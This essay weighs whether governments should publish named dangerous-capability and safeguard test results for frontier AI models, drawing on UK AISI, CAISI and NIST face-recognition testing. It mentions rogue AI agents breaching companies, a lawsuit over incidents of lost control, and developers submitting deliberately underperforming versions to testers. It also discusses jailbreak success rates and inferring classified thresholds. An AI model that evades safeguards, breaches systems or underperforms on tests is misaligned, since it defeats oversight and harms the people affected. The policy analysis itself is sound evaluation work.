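A ranking requires publishing only exact scores with comparisons. In FRTE, for example, NIST publishes each vendor's error rates but keeps the software and most of the test photographs private. No ranking requires publishing the material in the last row of the table, such as jailbreaks, so the risk of releasing them is not a reason to oppose a ranking.

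Publishing very little can also mislead people. The *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* paper warns that a bare statement that a review took place may create a false sense of security, because readers may assume the company passed. Bostrom makes a similar point about partial information, where the best remedy is sometimes to provide more of it.

An attacker learns little more from an exact score than from a band such as "rarely" or "usually". If UK AISI's scores of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos were the chance of each attempt working, an attacker would need about 1.40 attempts per success with one model and 1.46 with the other, a difference too small to notice. He would notice the difference on the simulated network attack, where he would need about ten attempts per success with Kimi K3 and one or two with the best American model, but he could already learn this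 from the bands. An agency that replaces its scores with bands therefore gives up most of the ranking and gains little security.

Publishing the test tasks is riskier than publishing the results. A set of biology or chemistry questions can show attackers which dangerous topics are promising, which is an attention hazard even if every answer is in a textbook. ExploitBench's tasks help attackers less because the vulnerabilities they use are already public.

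The clearest danger comes from publishing test methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some dangerous-capability testing as an area of mutual interest, but warns that techniques for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. It also mentions a model that reliably gave bomb-making instructions if the user put the request in an unusual format. Researchers found this only after the model's release. The document names the format in a couple of words, and a reader needs nothing more to use the method, so redacting the technical details of such a weakness would achieve nothing.

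### The case for secrecy

The security argument against publishing is based on capabilities that AI systems already have. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* on 4 August that the White House had completed its testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. An official deciding that month whether to publish a hacking score had good reason to be careful.

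A criminal who wants help breaking into company networks can choose among several models, but he has limited money and cannot easily tell a developer's advertising from the truth. A free government ranking would show him which model is most capable. The ranking would be as useful to him as to an honest buyer, because the testers run the same tasks on every model, switch off safeguards that might hide its real ability, and have no product to sell.

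A foreign state could learn more. It may be able to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a score for an unreleased model would help it decide which company to break into. A laboratory that is behind also learns from the scores how far it is from the frontier and that the frontier can be reached, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. He adds that a country's own military research can strengthen its enemies when the findings leak. Testing is research of this kind, and it creates findings that could leak.

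Outsiders can also combine published results to work out details of the government's own tests. Suppose the NSA announced which models had crossed its classified threshold. Anyone could run the same models on a public hacking test. If every model above the threshold scored at least 41 on the public test and every model below it scored 38 or less, the threshold would correspond to a public score between 38 and 41, and each new announcement could narrow the range. A developer could then tune its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government would learn how much hacking ability the NSA will tolerate.

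Exact scores would reveal more than a yes-or-no result. An outsider with scores for 20 models could look for the mixture of public tasks that best reproduces them, to work out which skills the secret test measures. This works only if the public and secret tests measure similar things, which they probably do, since both concern hacking. NIST limits vendors' submissions partly for a similar reason.

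Publishing a result is most hazardous when the model is already in use and has an unrepaired weakness. Open-weight models are the extreme case, because nobody can recall or repair the copies that people have downloaded. Yet the American government has been most open about Chinese open-weight models, where this reasoning calls for the most care. UK AISI and CAISI published their cyber results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 described, in general terms, the kind of request that the model never refused.

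The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports are hard to reconcile with the view that capability scores are too dangerous to publish. Officials can reasonably answer that GLM-5.2's users can remove its refusals anyway, and that a report showing Kimi K3 to be significantly weaker than the best American models would lead a serious attacker to look elsewhere. But the obvious place to look is an American model, and the GLM-5.2 report included scores for three.

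### How good are the replies?

The most common reply is that developers already publish this information. Their system cards report tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) describes. If a company has publicly said that its model is very good at finding software flaws, a government result that agrees gives an attacker little new information.

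Some specialists want the cards to contain more. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for public reports on chemical and biological tests, covering what the tests measure, how the developer ran them and how the results affected its decisions. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, and produced a three-page template. The experts consulted may not endorse all of it, but the project suggests that experts in one of the most sensitive areas think the public can safely have a good deal of detail.

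The weakness of this reply is that publication depends on the developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 43 per cent for openness about test results. The company said it aimed to tell the authorities if a model reached a critical capability and posed a serious unmitigated risk, but it kept discretion over what to tell them and did not commit to publishing reports when it released a model. A government that publishes test results for such a company's models may well reveal something new.

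Bostrom would also object to the assumption that public facts can do no further harm. The scores in system cards come from different tests run under different conditions, so readers have to work to compare them. A government ranking removes that work. Making the scores comparable is the ranking's main benefit and also the main way it adds to the hazard, so pointing out that the information is already public doesn't fully answer the objection.

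The argument that publication helps defenders is stronger. Trump's June order directed officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get AI-based security tools, including "covered frontier models" where appropriate (Federal Register). Few of these organisations employ anyone cleared to read a classified assessment. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that models were outgrowing the existing hacking tests, and that without new tests corporate security teams would have no clear way to predict what the models could do. Most of those teams will still have no clear way to do so if the new tests are classified.

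An attacker also doesn't need a published average, because he can try a model on his own target and keep whatever works. A hospital, though, has to prepare for what any attacker might manage with any model. The intelligence agencies of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand seem to accept that defenders need some information. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* covers their joint public warning that AI models capable of causing havoc in computer networks were "months away" from general availability.

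A hospital defending its network doesn't need to know which company made the strongest model. It would learn nearly as much from a statement that the best available model completes a 32-step attack on a simulated network in six out of ten attempts. Defenders' needs therefore justify publishing the level of capability, but only defenders who are choosing a model for their own security work need the companies' names.

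The third reply is that secrecy hides bad testing. Bostrom, who takes information hazards more seriously than most, quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's complaint that for many insiders, access to secrets is "the chief source of their power", so they naturally come to see publication as dangerous. Bostrom adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside testers often get only limited access to a model and a few days to use it, so they can miss a dangerous ability. UK AISI and Apollo, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders know this because Anthropic published it. If the testing had been classified, they could not have told whether it was rushed or thorough.

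Publication can also make testing worse. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would become public. Testers might become similarly cautious if they expected all their internal arguments to be published. An agency can avoid most of this problem by publishing its scores and test conditions while keeping its discussions private.

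Trying to conceal something can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Something similar happened to CAISI on a small scale. According to the Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, White House officials had told the centre to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and the page's disappearance then became news. The coverage was about government policy and taught nobody anything about hacking. A clumsy attempt to hide a particular weakness in a model could do much more harm.

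The replies narrow the security case against publication but do not remove it. That case is very strong for methods, fairly strong for some test tasks and the exact position of a classified threshold, and much weaker for scores of models already on sale.

### Capability advertising

A published dangerous-capability result can also do harm by promoting the model and so rewarding its developer, an effect called capability advertising. Buyers and investors may put more money into a model because a test shows that it is powerful, which gives developers a reason to build more of the same ability. This can happen even if no attacker reads the result. Would-be misusers may also choose the model because the test shows that it is powerful, but that harm overlaps with the security case.

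Companies can easily turn official test results into advertising, as face recognition shows. The American vendor ROC announced that it was the "#1 Western vendor" for investigative searches in NIST's tests. In verification, it claimed first place among Western vendors and third in the world, so the regional category left out the two companies ahead of it. Its charts also compared it only with Western vendors. For identification, it advertised second place among Western providers and the fastest search of any vendor, 1.45 seconds for a database of 12 million people.

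Vendors can advertise their results without ranking near the top. In a round with 203 algorithms, two from Cognitec ranked in the twenties on mugshot searches, while Microsoft and NEC topped several categories. Cognitec still announced that the results confirmed its technology's solid market position, according to Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*. Such claims are mostly harmless because they advertise accuracy, which customers should want, and NIST requires vendors to add that a result isn't an endorsement.

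A warning about a frontier model's dangerous capabilities can also advertise the model. Anthropic initially held back a full public release of Mythos and let a limited group of companies and organisations use it to look for security flaws, then released a public version with extra safeguards in June 2026 (Gizmodo). The model's skill at finding flaws was the reason for the delay and also the reason a security team would want access. A statement about that skill could frighten a minister and interest a customer without Anthropic exaggerating anything.

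A company preparing to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product is powerful enough to worry the NSA. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order creating the classified hacking tests, Anthropic disclosed that it had filed confidentially to go public, and OpenAI was reportedly considering doing the same. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) described the timing as "not incidental".

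The limited release of Mythos, the later public version and the date of the filing are all documented. It is conjecture that the warnings won customers or raised Anthropic's value, or that the company issued them for that purpose. The same facts also fit an innocent explanation, in which a developer whose model can find flaws in other people's software has a sound safety reason to let the owners of that software use it first, and loses sales while it waits. A flotation could eventually provide better evidence, because a company selling shares has to describe both its attractions and its risks to investors, and Anthropic might present the hacking ability as either.

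There is even less evidence about would-be misusers. After Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for all foreign nationals. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the department that foreign adversaries might exploit a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The suspension shows that officials were worried about misuse, but it is not evidence that an attacker has ever picked a model because of a published test score. Anyone interested in hacking could already learn from news coverage that Mythos was good at it, and a government score would mainly have made the claim more believable.

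### Ranking capability or ranking safeguards

In a ranking by dangerous capability, unlike in FRTE, it is unclear whether a developer should want to come first. Developers have an incentive to make their models better at hacking if customers and investors reward first place. If first place instead brings a government review or a ban on foreign users, a developer has an incentive to score low and may give the testers a version that performs badly. A developer that trains the ability out, as a safety official might hope, falls to the bottom and appears to have a weaker product.

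The ranking can also put the wrong model at the top. In this invented example, testers measure how often each model completes an attack with its safeguards off, and then how often malicious requests get past the safeguards when they are on.

| Invented model | Attacks completed, safeguards off | Malicious requests that get past the safeguards | Attacks completed per 100 requests by an ordinary user |
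|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 3 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 20 |

The last column multiplies the other two, which assumes that requests that get through are as likely to succeed as any others. A capability ranking makes A look more dangerous, but an ordinary criminal with a subscription would get nearly seven times as much help from B. A is the greater danger only if somebody steals its weights or gets around all its safeguards, a real risk that an intelligence agency should care about a great deal. For the public, and for a company choosing a model for its staff, the last column matters more than the capability ranking.

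If an agency ranked the same models by the strength of their safeguards, A would come first, and almost everyone would agree that this was good. B could move up by blocking more attacks, provided its model still answered ordinary questions. A vendor that advertised its model as the hardest to misuse would be competing on something that protects other people.

The agency would need to measure how hard the safeguards are to break, not just whether they can be broken. UK AISI routinely got past those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and a table in which every model fails wouldn't help readers compare them. Without describing any attacks, the agency could report how many hours an expert team needed or what share of a fixed set of attacks succeeded.

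A safeguard ranking would still show attackers which model is easiest to abuse. That would help them more than a capability score when the weakly protected model is also a capable one, as the last column of the table shows. Anyone with both rankings could work out that column, so publishing both would help attackers more than publishing either alone. An agency worried about this could publish exact safeguard results and describe capability only in broad terms.

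Delaying publication would reduce the risk further. Software security researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish once it has had time to fix it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants compared AI disclosure to this practice, because disclosure helps people prepare but too much detail enables misuse. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can often add a filter before the results come out. The maker of an open-weight model can do little about copies people have already downloaded, so a delay would do little to reduce the risk from those models.

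Workshop participants also asked what protects a developer, tester or government body from legal or reputational consequences if it discloses a danger before anyone has fixed it. They warned that without protection, people may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how large the consequences can be, since an order cutting off every foreign user followed one apparent tip about a loophole. If a low place in a public ranking could have the same result, companies would have good reason to report their rivals' weaknesses and hide their own.

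## Would developers still submit models if results were public?

CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer hands it over. If public results led companies to refuse, governments would know much less about the strongest models before release and would have few results to publish. Yet hundreds of face recognition developers submit algorithms to NIST, which ranks them publicly, so publicity doesn't always drive companies away. A company's decision depends on what it expects to gain by taking part and what people will conclude if it doesn't.

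### What a developer weighs

Developers learn from outside testers. According to Charnock and colleagues, outsiders bring different methods and can find blind spots in a company's own tests or show that it has set its danger thresholds badly. With enough time, they can establish that a model is less dangerous than the company feared. Face recognition vendors also need outside tests because, as NIST's Patrick Grother told Kaye in *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*, they "generally have no idea how effective their algorithms are relative to somebody else's".

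A test can also make a company's claims more believable and bring in customers. The chief executive of Ever AI, an American vendor, spoke of "a pretty steady stream of customers" after NIST published its results, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*.

American AI developers also want to stay on good terms with the government. Gizmodo reports that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dispute wasn't about testing, but other developers could see how much a quarrel with officials might hurt them. *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that the voluntary framework set up by Trump's June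 order may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

Submitting a model also exposes a developer to possible leaks and delays. Charnock and his co-authors explain that testers who can retrain a model or examine its safety filters learn how to defeat its safeguards, which would help an attacker if that knowledge leaked. Testers may also be able to work out a model's size and design from log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Testers who work for several developers might unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Longer tests are more reliable, but they take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

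The researchers think a malicious or careless leak is unlikely and that companies can limit the risk with precautions common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically. They also point out that developers often volunteer for outside tests, which suggests the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks.

Most of these costs arise even if the results stay private. Let *F* be the value of the feedback to a company, *G* the value of government goodwill, and *C* the cost of staff time, delay and possible leaks. Publication adds *E*, the expected effect on the company's sales and reputation, which may be positive or negative.

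- With private results, the company takes part if *F* + *G* > *C*.
- With public results, it takes part if *F* + *G* + *E* > *C*.

A company that expects a good score has a positive *E* and may take part only because the results are public. Publication drives a company away only if the expected damage exceeds its other gains from taking part. An agency can therefore publish results and still keep many companies if it gives them detailed feedback and finishes its tests quickly.

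### Why silence can unravel

Economic theory gives a reason to expect even companies with mediocre products to take part. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers can prove how good their products are but don't have to, sceptical buyers treat silence as bad news, which pushes all but the worst sellers to disclose.

Suppose four face recognition vendors have error rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent. Each knows its own rate and can enter a free public test. Buyers can't see an unlisted vendor's error rate, so they assume it equals the average for all unlisted vendors.

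| Stage | Vendors not listed | Error rate buyers assume for them | Who gains by listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has listed | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% | 2.5% | The 1% and 2% vendors |
| The two best have listed | 3%, 4% | 3.5% | The 3% vendor |
| Three have listed | 4% | 4% | Nobody |

At the start, the 3 per cent vendor would have been happy to stay unlisted along with the others. Once the two best have listed, staying out makes it look worse than it is, so it lists too. The worst vendor gains nothing by listing and stays out, but buyers still know its error rate because it is the only one missing. They therefore learn as much from a voluntary test as from a compulsory one.

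Weaker vendors may stay out if testing is expensive. Suppose that entering costs each vendor as much as it would lose if buyers thought its error rate was 0.6 percentage points higher. The best vendor still enters. The 2 per cent vendor does too, because buyers would otherwise assume its error rate was 3 per cent, the average of the remaining three vendors (2, 3 and 4 per cent). The 3 per cent vendor stays out, because entering would lower buyers' estimate of its error rate by only half a point, from 3.5 to 3 per cent, which is worth less than the cost of entering. Buyers then can't distinguish it from the worst vendor.

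Buyers also have to notice which vendors are missing. If they keep assuming a 2.5 per cent error rate for every unlisted vendor, a vendor with a 3 per cent rate would hurt itself by listing. As Grother observed, a real vendor may also not know how good its product is, and it may stay off the list for that reason. NIST makes this worse by requiring companies to commit to publication before they see their scores.

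The American framework for frontier models can't produce this kind of pressure, because neither the government nor the company has to reveal whether a model went through it. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer refused or took part without saying so.

### When buyers and officials want different scores

The example also assumes that everyone agrees a lower error rate is better. There is no such agreement about dangerous capabilities, which customers may want and officials fear. If four frontier models completed a simulated cyberattack in 10, 30, 50 and 70 per cent of attempts, some customers might prefer the model that worried officials most.

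After the June order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users, the developer of the strongest model may fear restrictions more than it wants extra sales. The developer of the weakest may not want to reveal that it has fallen behind. If both stay out and the other two list, the unlisted models average 40 per cent, the same as the listed ones. Readers then can't tell whether a missing model is weak or alarmingly capable, so its developer has no bad assumption to correct by listing it.

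Other outcomes are possible. If developers care mainly about customers, those with the strongest models will join the public ranking first and the rest may follow, which would produce a full ranking and a lot of capability advertising. If they care mainly about avoiding government attention, those with the weakest models will join first. We can't use the theory to predict which would happen without knowing whether customers or the government matter more to each company.

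The theory works better for safeguards, because nearly everyone wants a model to resist misuse and hijacking. A developer that stayed out of a well-known safeguard ranking would invite the assumption that its safeguards were poor. The theory also works for ordinary skills. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas under its AI Technology Evaluation programme. If NIST names the entrants and publishes their scores, the list will be better evidence than theory of whether developers submit models when results are public.

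### Amazon and Clearview

Face recognition offers a real-world test of whether skipping a government evaluation hurts a company. In 2018 NIST tested 127 identification algorithms from 45 developers. Microsoft took part, but Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not, according to Kaye. Amazon and IBM were selling face recognition to American police at the time.

Amazon gave a technical reason. Its Rekognition software runs on the servers of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The campaign site Privacy SOS quotes the company as saying that Rekognition "can't be 'downloaded' for testing outside of AWS". Amazon added that testing the parts in isolation would not reproduce what customers used.

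Amazon didn't welcome other outside tests either. In January 2019 it disputed the audit by Raji and Buolamwini, which had found that its software often got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong. Amazon objected that the researchers had used a version from before significant improvements in November. It also argued that they had tested facial analysis, which estimates attributes such as sex, when police would use facial recognition, which matches faces. Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing* covers the response and the favourable results of Amazon's own testing. The two tasks do differ, but NIST was offering to test recognition, and Amazon had not entered.

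Grother told Kaye that NIST doesn't ask vendors for source code, intellectual property or training data. Privacy SOS points out that 99 other developers, including Microsoft and Toshiba, managed to package their software for NIST's 2019 demographic study.

Amazon's reason is still partly valid. NIST tests a file on its own computers with no network connection, while Amazon sells a service made of connected parts. If NIST used the live service, it would have to send its private photographs to Amazon, which could then study them. Amazon could build a special version for the test, but NIST would then be scoring software that no customer could buy.

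The economists' theory implies that buyers would have assumed Amazon stayed out because its software was poor. Federal buyers may well have done so. A vice-president at NEC's American company said that federal agencies "don't make buying decisions without checking with NIST", Biometric Update reports. But some local police forces bought from Amazon and IBM, perhaps because they didn't know about the test, accepted the technical explanation or trusted a famous brand. A company can stay out without losing much business if its customers don't check.

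In October 2023, more than three years after it paused police use of Rekognition, Amazon let an outside laboratory test part of the software. iBeta's *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023) confirms that the laboratory, which is accredited through NIST's programme for private laboratories, spent two weeks testing the software's face liveness check on a Samsung phone. This check tries to detect whether the camera is facing a real person or something like a photograph or a mask. The test included a component running on Amazon's servers, so outsiders can test at least some of the cloud service. But it didn't measure how accurately Rekognition matches faces, and it is unclear whether Amazon has ever submitted that function to NIST.

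Clearview AI, which sells police a search engine built on face photographs collected from the internet, also stayed out at first. It entered NIST's verification test in 2021. *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a field of more than 300 developers and 1,014 algorithms. Clearview entered the identification test later, although that test is much closer to what police do when they search for a stranger. Buyers therefore have to check which test a vendor entered, because a good verification score doesn't show how well a product searches a large database.

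### How UK AISI lost access in September 2026

UK AISI depends on American companies for the most capable models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of approved partners without first letting UK AISI test it, though American testers did get access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access.

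Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing in June. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, on the Greek site enikos.gr, explains that the companies had to choose between refusing UK AISI and displeasing the White House.

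A senior American official gave a security reason for the request, saying the government wanted to review the models and protect American systems before partners received them. The official added that these were American companies and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Publicity might also have been a reason, since UK AISI publishes alarming results with companies' names attached, and officials who had silenced their own centre could have disliked seeing its British counterpart publish similar findings. But none of the accounts of the request mentions published results.

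National policy also explains Anthropic's behaviour better than a dispute over publicity does. The company kept Mythos 5.1 from every foreign organisation, including those that publish nothing, and announced that it was working with the US government to give more partners access at home and abroad. If it had mainly been worried about bad publicity, it could have excluded only UK AISI.

Around the same time, OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits the official's account poorly. If the policy covered every new frontier model, officials may have finished testing Astra first or made an exception. Alternatively, Anthropic may have been more cautious than it had to be, after the government forced it to cut off foreign users in June. Neither company gave a public explanation that would settle the question.

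The restriction lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Nobody reported that the institute had promised to publish less.

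UK AISI continued to publish results. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed "Zero Energy", the hardest simulated cyberattack it had designed. The test, a fictional company's computer network, had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that both models carried out original security research, which the institute had never seen a model do on its own. The institute also warned that its findings were "a floor, not a ceiling" and planned to test other companies' models.

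If OpenAI and other developers keep giving UK AISI their models after this, that will be good evidence that they can tolerate named results. Earlier cases also suggest that developers can. In November 2024 CAISI and UK AISI published that they had got past Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic still let UK AISI test later models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up with CAISI in May 2026, when its named reports were already public. But two occasional reports full of warnings about comparison are much milder than a permanent league table, so we can't conclude from these cases that the same companies would accept one.

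### What US law lets the government keep private

A company is more willing to hand over a secret if officials can't legally pass it on. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authority. Employees who break this law can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. The law doesn't stop officials from publishing information if the company has agreed, which is why a signature on NIST's entry form matters.

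The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but an exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information "obtained from a person", which includes a company. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided that information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Model weights and design documents would easily fit this description. But the government produces the test scores, and courts have generally held that the exemption doesn't cover information the government generated, so a developer can't count on it to keep a score secret. Officials could still withhold a score on other grounds, for instance because the NSA had classified it.

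Cooperative research and development agreements, which are contracts between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, can fill some of this gap. The law allows but doesn't require the laboratory to keep results from the joint work private for up to five years if they would have been confidential business information had the partner supplied them. FedScoop describes a collaborative research agreement behind the DualChem benchmark, and Scale still published its pooled results. The government hasn't published its agreements with frontier developers, so outsiders can't tell which of these protections the developers have.

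Besides confidentiality, the June executive order promises developers who join the voluntary framework that the government will limit how it uses their models and guard against insiders who might leak them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

Nothing in this law stops an agency from protecting a company's secrets while publishing its score. NIST does both in the face recognition agreement. It protects the software and keeps confidential any documents that qualify as business secrets under the Freedom of Information Act, but the test data belong to the programme, not the company. NIST also states that its promises don't override the right of government employees to report a serious danger to Congress or an inspector general. CAISI could offer frontier developers similar terms, but persuading them to sign would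 be difficult.

### What developers have asked for

Besides calling for a stronger CAISI in June 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News. It could want this without wanting a public ranking, because a capable federal centre could give it useful feedback and a single place to go for testing.

OpenAI has also endorsed public reporting. In November it announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The company wrote that public reporting from independent assessments "can give people a clearer view" of how developers manage risk, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, far more than NIST asks of a face recognition vendor.

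The announcement came in the same week that California sued OpenAI over what the state described as 80 incidents of lost control. OpenAI acknowledged that the plan also supported its promises under the White House Accord, so its motives were probably mixed. OpenAI also controls much of the arrangement, since it chose the four assessors and agreed a different task with each. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The reports will cover only one company, so readers won't be able to compare its results with rivals' on the same tests.

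Anthropic has accepted both American and British tests, but in September it put the US government's wishes ahead of UK AISI's access. It declined to comment on the White House request.

Microsoft went furthest, though that was in 2018 and concerned face recognition. In a speech that December, its president, Brad Smith, mentioned the company's strong NIST results and asked for a law to make other vendors allow independent tests for accuracy and unfair bias. One would expect this from a company near the top of a ranking, since the law would force rivals missing from it, including Amazon, to reveal how their products compared. Smith may also have believed the law was right, and Microsoft's interest in it doesn't make it a bad idea.

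### If testing were compulsory

Some of the bills before Congress would make testing compulsory, which would weaken the argument that publicity drives companies away. A developer could no longer respond to an embarrassing report by withholding its next model from testing, and its rivals couldn't avoid comparison by staying out. The agency would not need buyers to notice which developers were missing or agree on which scores were good. The argument that a published result could help attackers would still apply, because it doesn't depend on whether developers volunteer.

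A developer legally required to submit a model could still limit what testers learn. It could hand over the finished product but refuse to switch off its safeguards, explain how it trained the model or lend engineers to fix problems with the test. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access that only lets testers type in requests and read the answers from deeper access to the model's internal workings, which can reveal more of its dangerous abilities. A law would have to specify the kind of access, the time allowed and the version to be tested. Otherwise a company that feared the published result could obey the law and still make the test uninformative.

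Companies that now cooperate willingly might also do only what the law required. An agency could lose some of the informal help it gets today but gain access to developers that had refused to take part. Whether this improves testing depends on how many developers now refuse, and outsiders can't know that while participation in the American framework stays confidential.

A country can also compel only the companies within its reach. Britain could require tests before a model goes on sale there, but it couldn't easily make an American company hand over a model the US government wanted to keep at home. Narayan said he was "very confident" that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

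## What forms lie between a public ranking and a private report?

An agency that fears losing access to new models can still publish something. It can hide the companies' names, pool their results, report on one model at a time, wait until the developer has repaired the weakness, or leave the reporting to the developer. UK AISI has used all of these since 2024. For more than four decades, the American nuclear industry has used another form, a ranking that only its members see.

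### Colour names in place of company names

UK AISI published its first test results on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. It had tested publicly available models from companies it described only as "major labs", and it called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

UK AISI's original results give chemistry and biology scores for five models, each identified by a colour. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an October 2024 post by AISI, puts the number at four, probably because AISI's safeguard results leave out Yellow.

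The institute ran four groups of tests, not all of them on every model:

- **Hacking.** The best models solved more than half of 83 puzzles written for secondary school pupils, but made little progress on 12 written for university students.
- **Chemistry and biology.** Most models answered over 600 private questions about as well as experts with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often.
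- **Working as an agent.** Purple and Blue finished between 20 and 40 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert less than an hour, and none of the longer ones. Green finished fewer than 10 per cent of the short tasks.
- **Safeguards.** After a simple attack, all four models tested answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts. Green answered up to 28 per cent of the private harmful questions with no attack at all.

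A minister could learn a lot from these anonymised results, including that safeguards were weak across the industry and that the models knew more science than their hacking scores might suggest. But the results would be no use to a school choosing a chatbot, because the colour names hide which product was Green, the one the school would most want to avoid.

UK AISI probably didn't need the companies' permission for these tests, because the models were on sale and it attacked their safeguards only through the same interface any customer's software uses. But it also wanted to test unreleased models, and had by then tested at least one. In the same month the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that UK AISI could get access to models only if the companies agreed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. UK AISI may have hidden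 the names to stay on good terms with the companies, though it gave no reason.

Readers immediately started guessing which models had been tested. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* quotes the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was almost certainly right, because UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) dates the tests to April and the two companies announced those products in mid-May.

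A determined reader could have run the same tests on the likely models and looked for matching scores. Ninety-five of the hacking puzzles and one of the two sets of harmful questions were public, and UK AISI had released its testing software. Each model kept the same colour in every test, so identifying it in one would reveal its results in the others. If the reader knew which five models were in the group, there would be 120 ways to match them to the colours, and identifying two would leave six. Anonymity is weak protection when so few companies build frontier models, although updates to the models and small differences in the set-up would make some matches doubtful.

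UK AISI sent each developer detailed findings on its own model, from which the developer could presumably recognise its colour and see how it compared with four unnamed rivals. This feedback is useful, and a competitive company might act on it, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Anonymity also makes every company look suspect, so one with good safeguards would do better if it were named. In this case all four models did badly, so no company lost much by being anonymous.

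### Trends pooled across companies

In December 2025 UK AISI published results from two years of testing without labelling individual models, even by colour. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the change was meant to promote openness, improve public understanding and "cut through hype and misinformation".

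UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. Most of its charts show the best score any model had reached by each date. The institute wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

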